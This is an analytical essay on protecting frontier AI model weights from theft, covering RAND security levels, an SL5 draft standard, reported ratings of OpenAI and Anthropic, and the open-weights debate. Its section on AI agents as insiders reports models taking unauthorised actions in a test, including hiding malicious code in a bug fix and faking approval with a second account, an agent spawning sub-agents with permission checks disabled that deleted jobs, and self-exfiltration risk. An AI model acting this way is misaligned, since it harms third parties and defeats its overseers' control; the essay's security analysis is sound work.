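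The task force published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim for 2028 or 2029, which fits RAND's estimate of five years. Their draft covers only what a developer must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. They thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for their input but say this does not imply endorsement.

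The draft requires all work on the most sensitive models to take place on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility. Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and researchers may not experiment there interactively. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if the other defences fail. Anything too big for this limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices, which might rule out training one model at several sites.

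The facilities follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have interlocking doors and shielding against stray radio signals. Wireless devices are not allowed, and there are windows only where safety codes require them. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. The chips have to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access. Current chips don't meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial suppliers do not try to defend against physical attacks.

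New hardware could help protect weights. RAND recommended devices that answer queries without ever releasing the weights, and *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, likewise argues for dedicated hardware. The agenda still counts defending weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

Personnel may be as hard to secure as technology. Thiergart and colleagues designed five levels of vetting to come as close to government security clearance as a private company can, but they doubt this is enough. Thiergart thinks American clearance procedures are too slow for the industry, which also employs many foreigners it cannot replace. Keeping staff and data centres together would help, but she doesn't expect the best engineers to move to the desert.

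Outside data is another open problem because it may contain hidden instructions or examples that corrupt a model. The draft requires developers to hold and screen all such data before use, although it states that no existing method reliably detects tampering by a sophisticated attacker.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to pay for and own highly secure AI data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against top-priority state operations. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) estimates that a top-priority government effort could get from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months. That is much faster than RAND's five years, but Dean assumes the defenders would have AI systems with superhuman security skills. In anonymous polls he cites,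 security professionals mostly agreed that companies would need government help.

The task force's draft covers training and internal use, not selling access to the public. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a model could answer users at all under SL5. The draft's limited scope matters because an attacker can steal the weights from whichever copy is least protected. Putting the weights of Mythos 5 into an enclave would achieve little while the same weights served Fable 5's customers from ordinary data centres.

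### How much protection a level promises

"State-level security" means SL4 or SL5, but neither makes theft by a state impossible. RAND's wording gets more cautious towards the top of the scale. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. These definitions contain no percentages or time limits. A useful definition needs both, because an attacker who can keep trying for decades will probably succeed.

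Under one proposed definition of state-proof security, even one of China's three most important hacking operations of the year would have an 80–90% chance of failing to steal the weights over two years, so *p* would be 10–20%. Dean instead defines each level as a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing the weights within two months.

Dean's definition is weaker over the long run, although it sounds stricter. If the risk is the same in every two-month period, a system with a 95% chance of surviving each one has only a 54% chance of surviving all twelve periods in two years. To reach 80–90% over two years, it would need a 98–99% chance of surviving each period. The risk probably isn't constant, since an attacker may spend a year quietly preparing and then copy the weights within days, but the example shows that a percentage is hard to interpret unless the period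 is stated.

The number of attackers matters too. A system that has a 95% chance of stopping any one OC4 operation has a 60% chance of stopping all of ten independent ones. A developer could therefore meet a sensible definition of SL4 and still lose its weights to an ordinary state operation because many agencies had tried.

A more basic objection is that nobody can promise even an 80% chance of keeping a file in daily use secure for two years. Programs have to read the weights, and people have to maintain the machines and replace parts. Each of these activities gives an intelligence service another opening, and RAND's list of attack routes may omit some of the methods such services use. Companies might also reject the isolation and supplier restrictions that SL5 requires, then adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Some of RAND's experts held that no system could seriously hinder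 a top-priority state operation, although others believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone.

Testing can't easily settle this disagreement. A friendly team can attack the system and find weaknesses, but if it fails, a thousand people with a billion dollars and years to work might still succeed. There are few top-priority operations to learn from, and the victim of a successful one may never find out. Any figure for SL5 will therefore remain a matter of judgement, even after someone has built such a system.

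The objection is a convincing argument that the measures cannot guarantee security, but not that they are useless. Reducing a state's chance of stealing the weights from 95% to 60% would still be a large improvement, and so would making the theft take two years instead of two months. Thiergart does not promise that SL5 would keep every state out, but she is confident that defenders can at least make attacks much more expensive.

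## How well leading developers protect their weights in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop crime syndicates and rogue employees but not governments. The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper described both companies as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The EconoTimes article adds that Reuters could not independently verify the story.

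Brianna Rosen, one of two former US officials who spoke on the record, worked at the National Security Council and has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security practices. She told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against a country like China. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These steps, which resemble RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5, could slow the companies' research. Rosen also wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and expert help.

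Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks leading AI developers spend too little on security given the risks they themselves describe. She says they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can read published policies and talk to staff but can't check whether an alarm goes off when somebody copies a very large file. But outsiders can miss weaknesses as easily as defences, so the rating could be too high or too low. The objection also doesn't undermine RAND's main point, since Anthropic itself had written in August that its security was not good enough against capable states. The remaining disagreement is about whether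 the company has quite reached SL3, which affects how well it can protect its weights from criminals and insiders.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic publishes an assessment of its models' dangers every few months. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* has an appendix on how the company protects the weights of its more capable models under a standard called ASL-3, which is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. The standard covers attacks by cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes attacks by "sophisticated insiders", by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and by about ten other groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks out of zero-days.

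Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated, regardless of their skill, if they have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Its stated aim therefore covers only employees who have no ordinary way of reaching the weights. RAND's SL3 should also stop disgruntled researchers who already work with the weights, so Anthropic's aim falls short of SL3 on insiders. This gap fits the reported rating of "just below", and the evidence for it does not depend on anonymous sources.

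The February appendix lists ten notable security controls that work together. For example, a criminal gang might send an Anthropic engineer a link to a fake login page. Even if the engineer typed in a password, logging in would also require a hardware key that responds only to the genuine site. The gang also couldn't use its own computers, because only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. It might try to infect the engineer's laptop instead, but the laptop runs only software from an approved list.

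If the gang gets past all of this and takes over the engineer's account, a second employee still has to approve any request for access to the weights. The systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, and barriers within the network keep the gang from moving freely to more sensitive parts. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour. The gang also has to get the file out. Technical rules prevent it from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's control, a bandwidth limit slows any direct transfer, and the company centrally monitors for unusual activity.

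Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". Copying two terabytes within an hour requires a connection of about 4.4 gigabits per second. If the transfer stops when the session ends, a bandwidth limit below that rate would prevent a thief from copying that much before the next hourly login. Anthropic does not give the limit in the appendix.

The same controls are weaker against a state. A program with an undiscovered flaw stays on the approved list, and an intelligence service that can recruit one employee may be able to recruit a second to approve the request. Anthropic's list of controls also omits isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data and confidential computing, all of which RAND requires for SL4. Anthropic may have defences it did not list, but it does not claim to be ready for such attackers.

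The blogger at ai.rud.is found that the August report lists the same ten controls, but with caveats on six of them blacked out and no indication of which six. The February version marks a redaction in only one, the rule about a second employee's approval. The company has a good reason to hide the exceptions, since publishing them would help attackers, but several of the ten controls probably have gaps.

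In August Anthropic also stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could defend against sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. It gave three reasons for expecting the problem to get harder:

- It keeps adding computing power from different providers, and some of them have better security than others.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so more capable attackers will want the weights before the company can stop them.
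- As already mentioned, stricter safeguards elsewhere make theft more attractive by comparison.

The February appendix discusses none of these trends. The first seems especially serious, because a thief can choose the worst-protected provider. A developer that rents more servers to meet demand may become less secure even if it keeps improving the security of its own offices and software.

A company that assesses its own security may overlook some risks. Anthropic admitted in August that its February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as The Next Web reports. Contractors got the key to Mythos Preview on these platforms, and the route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, an October issue of his weekly newsletter, mentions that friendly testers also got into Anthropic's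 Slack, its internal chat system, through flaws in third-party products. Nobody has reported that either incident exposed any weights. But a spy who could read an AI company's internal chat would learn who has access to the weights and which colleagues usually approve requests.

### Staff of the cloud companies

Anthropic's weights are also on machines that other companies run. According to the February report, customers could use its main models through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A version for national security work ran on Amazon's separate networks for secret and top-secret material. People at these three companies may be able to get the weights without breaking into Anthropic, and critics have argued that Anthropic was therefore violating its own policy.

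Critics complained less about the size of the danger than about Anthropic's failure to keep its promise to protect its weights against corporate espionage. They imagined a senior Amazon executive who wants a copy of Claude. With the executive's backing, a team could go to a server running the model and read the weights from its memory, or change the hardware so that it writes them to a disk unencrypted. Anthropic's software controls would do little to stop them, because Amazon owns the server. One critic estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three cloud companies has a team capable of this, and about 6% that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

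The defence is that the policy never covered this case. An update on 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, and a person with physical control of a server clearly has access to a system that processes weights. Some people also found the scenario absurd, since a large cloud company would be risking its whole business to steal from a customer. Data centres have their own precautions against rogue employees.

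The critics answered that cloud staff are not insiders under the policy. The policy dealt with data centre companies separately, as suppliers and third-party environments, and required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard there. If every outsider with physical access to a server counts as an insider, the exception covers hundreds of people with no loyalty to Anthropic, which few readers of the policy would have expected.

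The critics have the stronger argument about the word "insider", because separate rules for outside data centres would have had little point if the people working there were already exempt. Anthropic has a better defence in the February report's other exclusion, which covers about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Amazon, Google and Microsoft plausibly belong on that list. "Corporate espionage" would then mean spying by companies less powerful than the ones that host the model, which is a strange but possible reading. The exclusion would still not cover a single corrupt technician acting without the employer's support.

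Anthropic has since replaced the policy. It called the old lists of required controls "overly rigid" and kept only the general aims of ASL-3, so whether it met the earlier standard is now partly a historical question. The exposure remains. Chips that protect the weights from whoever owns the machine would reduce it, but the SL5 Task Force found that current ones are not built to withstand physical attacks.

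If Google stole Claude's weights, it would be a commercial disaster for Anthropic, but Google would gain few dangerous abilities because it already has its own leading models. In the earlier formula, *h* is therefore small. The harm could be greater if a foreign intelligence service bribed a cloud technician to steal the weights, and that theft wouldn't need any executive's approval.

### Other developers

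The reported reviews rate only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer can keep out states would also apply to Google, Meta and xAI, but Anthropic knows no more about its competitors' systems than RAND knew about Anthropic's. The remark is almost certainly right about SL5, which is still years away, but it is less certain to be right about SL4.

Google owns data centres and designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on other companies' staff and might be expected to protect its weights best. Its own employees are still a risk, and one engineer left the company with hundreds of documents about those chips.

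For a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, such as Moonshot, theft matters only before release. Someone who stole Kimi K3 a month early would have had it only a month before everyone else. If such a company keeps a stronger model private, those weights need the same protection as Anthropic's, against American spies as well as criminals.

### AI in the hands of attackers

A security level depends on how capable the attackers are. If criminals acquire abilities that only states used to have, a developer can drop to a lower level without changing anything.

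This has begun to happen in ordinary hacking. On 10 September Anthropic reported that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly let AI run large parts of an attack instead of just helping with single tasks (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Its report covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases listed by CyberScoop include Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who mass-produced exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), and break-ins by associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos.

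Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that people worry too much about AI writing exploits and too little about the rest of an attack. Attackers also have to find targets, get in, move around the network and work out what to take, and AI lets them do each step faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. RAND's classes of attacker differ partly in how many skilled people they have, but a ten-person criminal group that can run AI agents around the clock is no longer limited to the work ten people can do.

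A chatbot can't give a criminal the spies and tampered hardware that a state can use to steal weights. CyberScoop's summary that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals therefore goes too far for weight theft. But a gang on another continent would rely on ordinary hacking anyway.

Even a partial improvement in attackers' abilities can make theft much more likely. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 30% chance of getting through each layer of defence had a 9% chance of getting through two. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 50%, the chance of getting through both rises to 25%. AI may also increase the number of capable groups. If each has a 2% chance of stealing a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten groups and 64% with fifty.

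In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested several models with their safeguards off and a connection to the internet. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times, ai.rud.is reports, and in ten of the runs the models took unauthorised actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, a model searched for its target by keyword and found the wrong one. It then registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor and offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. It used a second account to make it look as though someone else approved of the change.

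That is a supply chain attack, one of the routes by which RAND's experts already gave criminals good odds of success. Anthropic could cut off the people who misused Claude on its servers, but someone with stolen weights or a capable open-weight model could run such attacks for as long as they liked. They could also attack the suppliers of AI companies, so one theft of weights could help with another.

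Defenders can use AI too, and a developer can search its own code for flaws with models that nobody else has. This might eventually make software much harder to break into, but Anthropic expects attackers to stay ahead for now. Some defences, such as shielded buildings and new data centre chips, also take years to put in place, even though an AI may find a flaw overnight.

### AI agents as insiders

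The AI agents a developer runs internally are also a risk to its weights. They write code and operate machines, often with an employee's permissions, so an outsider who takes control of one gets much of what a bribed engineer could provide. An agent might also try to copy its own weights to outside computers, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) therefore lists weight security among the measures for blocking its own models, and also covers it in a separate appendix.

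Anthropic considers harm from self-exfiltration unlikely, mainly because it doubts that its current models can plan and act in secret. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping. He pointed to tests in which Claude models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. In three cases the models had gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the internet access to a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment. These environments probably held no weights, but Anthropic had thought they were cut off from the internet.

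In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a company cluster with very sensitive resources, according to ai.rud.is. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and people found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still does not cover everything that agents do on sensitive clusters.

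A quieter agent might have gone unnoticed, but to steal the weights it would still have had to get past the bandwidth limit and the requirement for a second employee's approval. These controls work the same way against a person or a program, so they become more valuable as agents do more of the work.

### Stronger models behind the same defences

A developer's most valuable weights may now be those of an internal model. In February Anthropic reported that none of its internal models was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which anybody could use. By 15 July, the cutoff date for its August report, Anthropic's most capable model was the internal "Model 2". Anthropic called it "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the August report.

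Model 2 may be further ahead of Mythos 5 at the work Anthropic cares about most. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, as Mowshowitz notes. But it was only about a month's progress ahead on Anthropic's general index of abilities. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release. Mowshowitz suggested other possible reasons for withholding it, such as that it was too dangerous or would help competitors catch up.

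A model that is good at AI research is an especially attractive target for a state with its own AI industry, because the state could use it to build better models. Yet Faisal writes that Anthropic's protections do not cover state attackers for any model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which includes Model 2. Anthropic could set a stricter limit on outgoing data for an internal model, but its published list of controls does not make clear whether it has done so for Model 2.

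Delaying a release temporarily creates a similar situation. In August OpenAI was holding back its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. During a delay, a developer can strengthen its safeguards and warn companies at risk of attack. But anyone who stole the weights during that time would have the model before most of the people who need to defend against it.

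AI companies also hold dangerous discoveries made with their models' help. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Mehta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that the officials did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. Still, eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to move to newer encryption methods as soon as possible. States already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a stolen method could expose secrets sent years ago.

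A spy could get such a method by stealing the model that found it and having the copy find it again, but this would take a lot of computing power and perhaps some luck. Stealing the written result would be much easier. A proof and a short program might take up 300 kilobytes, which would take under three seconds to copy at one megabit per second, so a bandwidth limit that delays the theft of weights by months would not prevent this. A spy might also find the method in the company's chat, where the researchers who discovered it have probably discussed it.

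## The argument that developers open to state theft gain little from withholding

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, so a capable government could probably take their weights. Some advocates of open weights treat this kind of weakness as a reason to publish. If China will get a model anyway, they argue, withholding it only keeps it from everybody else. In full, the argument has four premises:

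1. A capable state can take the weights of any developer below SL4.
2. It would do so before equally capable models are openly available.
3. Once it has them, the harms that withholding was meant to prevent follow much as if the developer had published the weights.
4. Withholding has real costs to research, competition and outside scrutiny.

If all four premises are true, withholding has drawbacks and little benefit for a developer below SL4, which would do better to publish. Advocates usually argue that theft is easy and that secrecy has significant drawbacks, but they seldom defend the two premises in between, which are weaker.

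### The case as its advocates make it

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known version of this argument in a July 2024 essay defending Meta's open models. He wrote that some people wanted to close models to keep them from China, "but my view is that this will not work", and he thought it would only disadvantage the US and its allies. He added, in a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies do little to make it harder. Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a one-terabyte drive, so he was right about the size.

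Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared Zuckerberg's essay with one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in the same month. Altman thought the US and its allies could still protect their AI infrastructure from Chinese intrusion. Zuckerberg assumed that Chinese spies were already inside and thought American companies should concentrate on staying ahead. Chavez noted that each man's view suited his company's business. OpenAI sells access to its models, while Meta mainly uses AI in its own products and doesn't want to depend on another company's models.

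The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar point in March 2024, in a quarrel on X with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. He argued that if AI was like atomic technology in 1943, it needed security like that of the Manhattan Project. American AI companies instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", he wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) quotes. He said China could simply bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he assumed that it was already "getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". Elon Musk agreed that theft would be easy for a state. Andreessen concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once, but he didn't mean it. According to *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024), he wanted to show that closed development was foolish.

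Andreessen gave a more general reason in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted in *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024). Software companies once hid their source code so that attackers couldn't find its flaws. He said this worked badly because attackers could easily get in, and the flaws were still there. More people look for flaws in published code, and developers have to write it to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

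This is good advice for software, but it applies poorly to weights. Publishing code improves security because people who find a flaw can fix it, and users then install the fixed version. A well-designed open program still relies on something secret, such as a password or an encryption key. The weights of a dangerous model are more like the key than the program. The worry is that someone will use the model in an attack, and outside reviewers can't prevent this by making the model safer, because an attacker with a copy has no reason to install the new version.

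Andreessen's firm, a16z, has kept to his view. The summary of one of its podcast episodes, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), calls keeping secrets "always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. But the number of Chinese employees is poor evidence of how many people, of any nationality, have access to the weights and would steal them.

### Unix, cryptography and copied music

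In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the software engineer Alec Muffett replies to RAND's study. RAND expects protecting models to become more important as they become more capable, and Muffett expects the opposite. He has seen earlier efforts fail to control the source code of the Unix operating system, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films.

Muffett develops only the Unix example. AT&T owned Unix and restricted access to its source code, but universities needed the code for research, so the company licensed it to them under strict conditions. People largely ignored the conditions and passed copies from hand to hand from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, which anyone could copy and change, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out. Muffett considers RAND's recommendations good practice for protecting something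 like a company's HR database, but useless for frontier weights. He thinks the way to compete is to give your work away and innovate faster than everyone else.

The history of Unix supports Muffett's argument less than he thinks. AT&T gave its code to universities, much as Meta gave LLaMA to approved applicants, whereas users of a hosted model never receive the weights. By Muffett's own account, people who had copies of the Unix code hoarded them because having the code gave them influence, so the leaks did not amount to publication. Programmers wrote Linux from scratch rather than copying leaked Unix code, so AT&T would have lost its position to competitors catching up even if it had guarded its code perfectly.

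The other two comparisons have similar problems. Everyone who bought a CD had the music on it. A programmer could write encryption software from a published description, but nobody can derive GPT-4's weights from a description of how it works.

AT&T and the record companies also wanted to protect their sales. A developer who withholds a model to prevent attacks judges success differently. If it could keep a model that helps with biological weapons away from terrorists for 20 years, the length of time AT&T's restrictions lasted, few people would call that a failure.

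### What a state can take

The premise that a capable state can take the weights is the best supported of the first three. According to *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, states and even less advanced hackers have broken into iPhones knowing only the phone number, modified Google's source code, and copied 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that even if a company began a crash programme, China could probably still take the weights of a human-level AI if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10%.

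However, the cases cited most often involve secrets other than weights. Andreessen wrote about research and code. Aschenbrenner describes an engineer named Ding who, according to his indictment, pasted Google's source files into Apple's Notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from the company's network. Nobody noticed at the time. This method works for text, but not for a file of more than a terabyte. A cleaner who plugs a device into a laptop may get passwords and documents, but a developer that has reached SL2 keeps no weights on laptops. Stealing weights therefore takes more than bribing one cleaner, but an intelligence service could use those passwords to get further in, so the premise that developers are open to state theft still holds.

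The premise also covers only states capable of stealing the weights. If a developer publishes its weights, every government gets them at once and for free, including those that could not have stolen them. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that reducing the number of parties able to steal a model is worthwhile even if the best hackers still can. This holds as long as it matters at all how many parties have the model, and which ones.

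### Why a state might wait

A state that can steal a model may not think the theft worthwhile. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, goes through what a thief could gain. He describes the post as hastily written, but it is a useful list:

- **Selling access to the public.** He expects no profit here. Russia, for example, has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price.
- **Learning how to build such models.** The weights reveal the architecture and little else. An exception would be a model that the developer had trained on its own internal documents, since a thief could ask it about them.
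- **Misuse.** The thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development.
- **Selling the weights to another state.** A buyer might pay more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that weights are worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind.
- **Early access to an unreleased model.** He considers this valuable if the model greatly speeds up AI research.

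Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could do two and a half years of research in six months, if it had enough chips to run the model at the necessary scale. Aschenbrenner fears this kind of theft most. In 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe for making it, but that stealing an automated AI researcher could erase America's entire lead.

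Whether a state would steal a model before an equal one is openly available depends heavily on the model. If it is already on sale and only a few months ahead of open models, the state can buy access or wait. A standard state operation may take a year on RAND's scale, by which time the theft might be pointless. Banerjee adds that a thief may get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances. A state that expected only one would have reason to save it for a better model. But if spies already had lasting access, as Andreessen assumed, copying each new model would take them little effort.

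When open models are close behind, withholding protects little, but theft has little to do with that. A state has a strong motive to steal the weights when open models are far behind. But withholding is also most valuable then, because everyone who can't steal the weights has to wait a long time for an equal model. This is a problem for the argument, which depends most on its third premise when theft is most likely.

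Zuckerberg has moved away from the argument. His August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, defends open models as a way to spread power and does not repeat the claim about espionage. It also describes "even a two-month advantage" in AI as "incredibly valuable", which is hard to reconcile with the view that withholding gains little. A company that publishes its best model at launch gives it to rivals on the first day, whereas spies need time and may fail. Zuckerberg could reply that a company's lead comes from its next model, not its current one, but this assumes that the current model doesn't help anyone build the next.

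Meta has also changed its approach to releasing weights. In Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta withheld the weights of its new model, Muse Spark (Fortune, 2026). *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to open weights in August with the small Muse Glimmer models and planned to publish the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2. Chinese spies were presumably no less capable in April than before, but Meta may have had commercial reasons for withholding Muse Spark. The threat of state theft doesn't weaken those reasons, because a foreign intelligence service with a secret copy takes no customers from Meta.

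### A stolen copy and a published one

The third premise is true of harm done by the thief itself. If a developer fears that a rival government will use its model for surveillance, hacking or faster AI research, a theft makes all of this possible, and publishing the weights afterwards would add little. But developers also withhold weights to keep them from criminals and terrorists, who do not get a copy just because a government has one.

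States have good reasons to keep a stolen model secret. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that governments capable of such a theft don't want terrorists to have the model either. Banerjee expects that exposure would hurt the state diplomatically. He says a developer could prove the theft by training the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase, then typing the phrase into any suspicious service. A state that published the weights or sold access to them would therefore risk being caught.

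The reply is that states sell, share and lose what they steal. Soviet spies took atomic secrets from Los Alamos. The Soviet Union did not publish them, but in the 1950s it gave substantial help to China's nuclear programme. The NSA lost a tool for exploiting a Windows flaw that it had discovered and kept for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware spread through the same flaw.

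A stolen model is easier to keep from other thieves than a hacking tool, which is small and has to be sent to other people's computers to be used. A model takes up a terabyte or more, and a government can use it for years while keeping the file in one data centre. It can also let an ally or a friendly hacking group use the model through its own servers, much as Anthropic does with its customers. But like the developer, the government then has a copy that other states will want to steal, and each agency or contractor that receives the weights is one more place to steal them from.

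The earlier example shows how much this matters. A state had an 80% chance of stealing the weights, a criminal group had a 5% chance, and each would do 100 units of harm. If *r* is the chance that a stolen copy passes from the state to the group, the group's overall chance of getting the weights is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8*r*).

| Chance that the state's copy reaches the group (*r*) | Group's chance of getting the weights | Harm from the group that withholding avoids | Total harm avoided, out of 200 |
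|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95 | 115 |
| 10% | 13% | 87 | 107 |
| 50% | 43% | 57 | 77 |
| 100% | 81% | 19 | 39 |

The third premise assumes the case in the table's bottom row. Withholding prevents at least half of the group's harm unless *r* is above about 60%. Also, only stolen copies that reach criminals before they can download an equally good model should count, because later copies are of no use to them.

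Nobody knows *r*, but it probably varies a lot between recipients. It may be fairly high for a close ally of the thief and for hackers who work for its government. It should be very low for a terrorist group that might attack the thief's own cities. Aschenbrenner worries about a different route, in which Russia, Iran and North Korea each steal the model for themselves. This would be very dangerous if one of them were reckless, but the model would still be in the hands of a few governments rather than everyone with an internet connection.

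In one respect, a secret theft is worse than publication, because the attacker has the model and many defenders do not. Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face relied on open models in responding to the July 2026 breach. Publishing the weights would help such defenders, but also every other attacker. A developer can get part of the benefit at less risk by giving vetted defenders hosted access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

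### What withholding costs

Almost everyone accepts that withholding weights has drawbacks. The 2026 industry letter that Microsoft organised argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and let many more people look for faults. Its signatories concede that open weights also carry risks. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, also signed the letter, while Anthropic did not.

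Dario Amodei replied to the letter in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026. He agreed with much of the letter and described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as "a public good". But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while even a crash programme like America's for Covid vaccines takes years to protect people. The letter's examples come from open-source software, where a defender can often send out a fix within hours.

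The harm from withholding also differs from model to model. Researchers who want to study how a large model works can use Kimi K3, so they lose less when Anthropic withholds a model that is only slightly better. They lose most when a closed model is far ahead of every open one, because they have no substitute. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario for control of AI is one in which leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Theft by a state would not reduce that danger, because the public would still have no access to the models.

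These drawbacks of withholding are a good reason to publish models that could do little harm, whether or not spies can steal them. They justify publishing a dangerous model only if they outweigh the harm that withholding would still prevent. Judging by the table, that harm can be great even when the state will probably succeed in stealing the weights.

### Whom the developer wants to keep out

The answer therefore depends on whom the developer is withholding the weights from.

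| Whom the developer wants to keep out | Security needed | What withholding gains at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and hackers looking for easy targets | SL1 or SL2 | Nearly everything, if the safeguards on hosted access hold |
| Crime syndicates and terrorist groups | SL3 | Most of it, unless a state passes on a copy |
| A capable state using a standard operation | SL4 | Some delay and a chance that the theft fails |
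| A leading state for which the model is a top priority | SL5 | Very little |

In his statement, Amodei is most worried that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. He writes that whether those governments release their models as open weights is "irrelevant" to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. His secondary concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned, and he thinks open weights may increase these risks.

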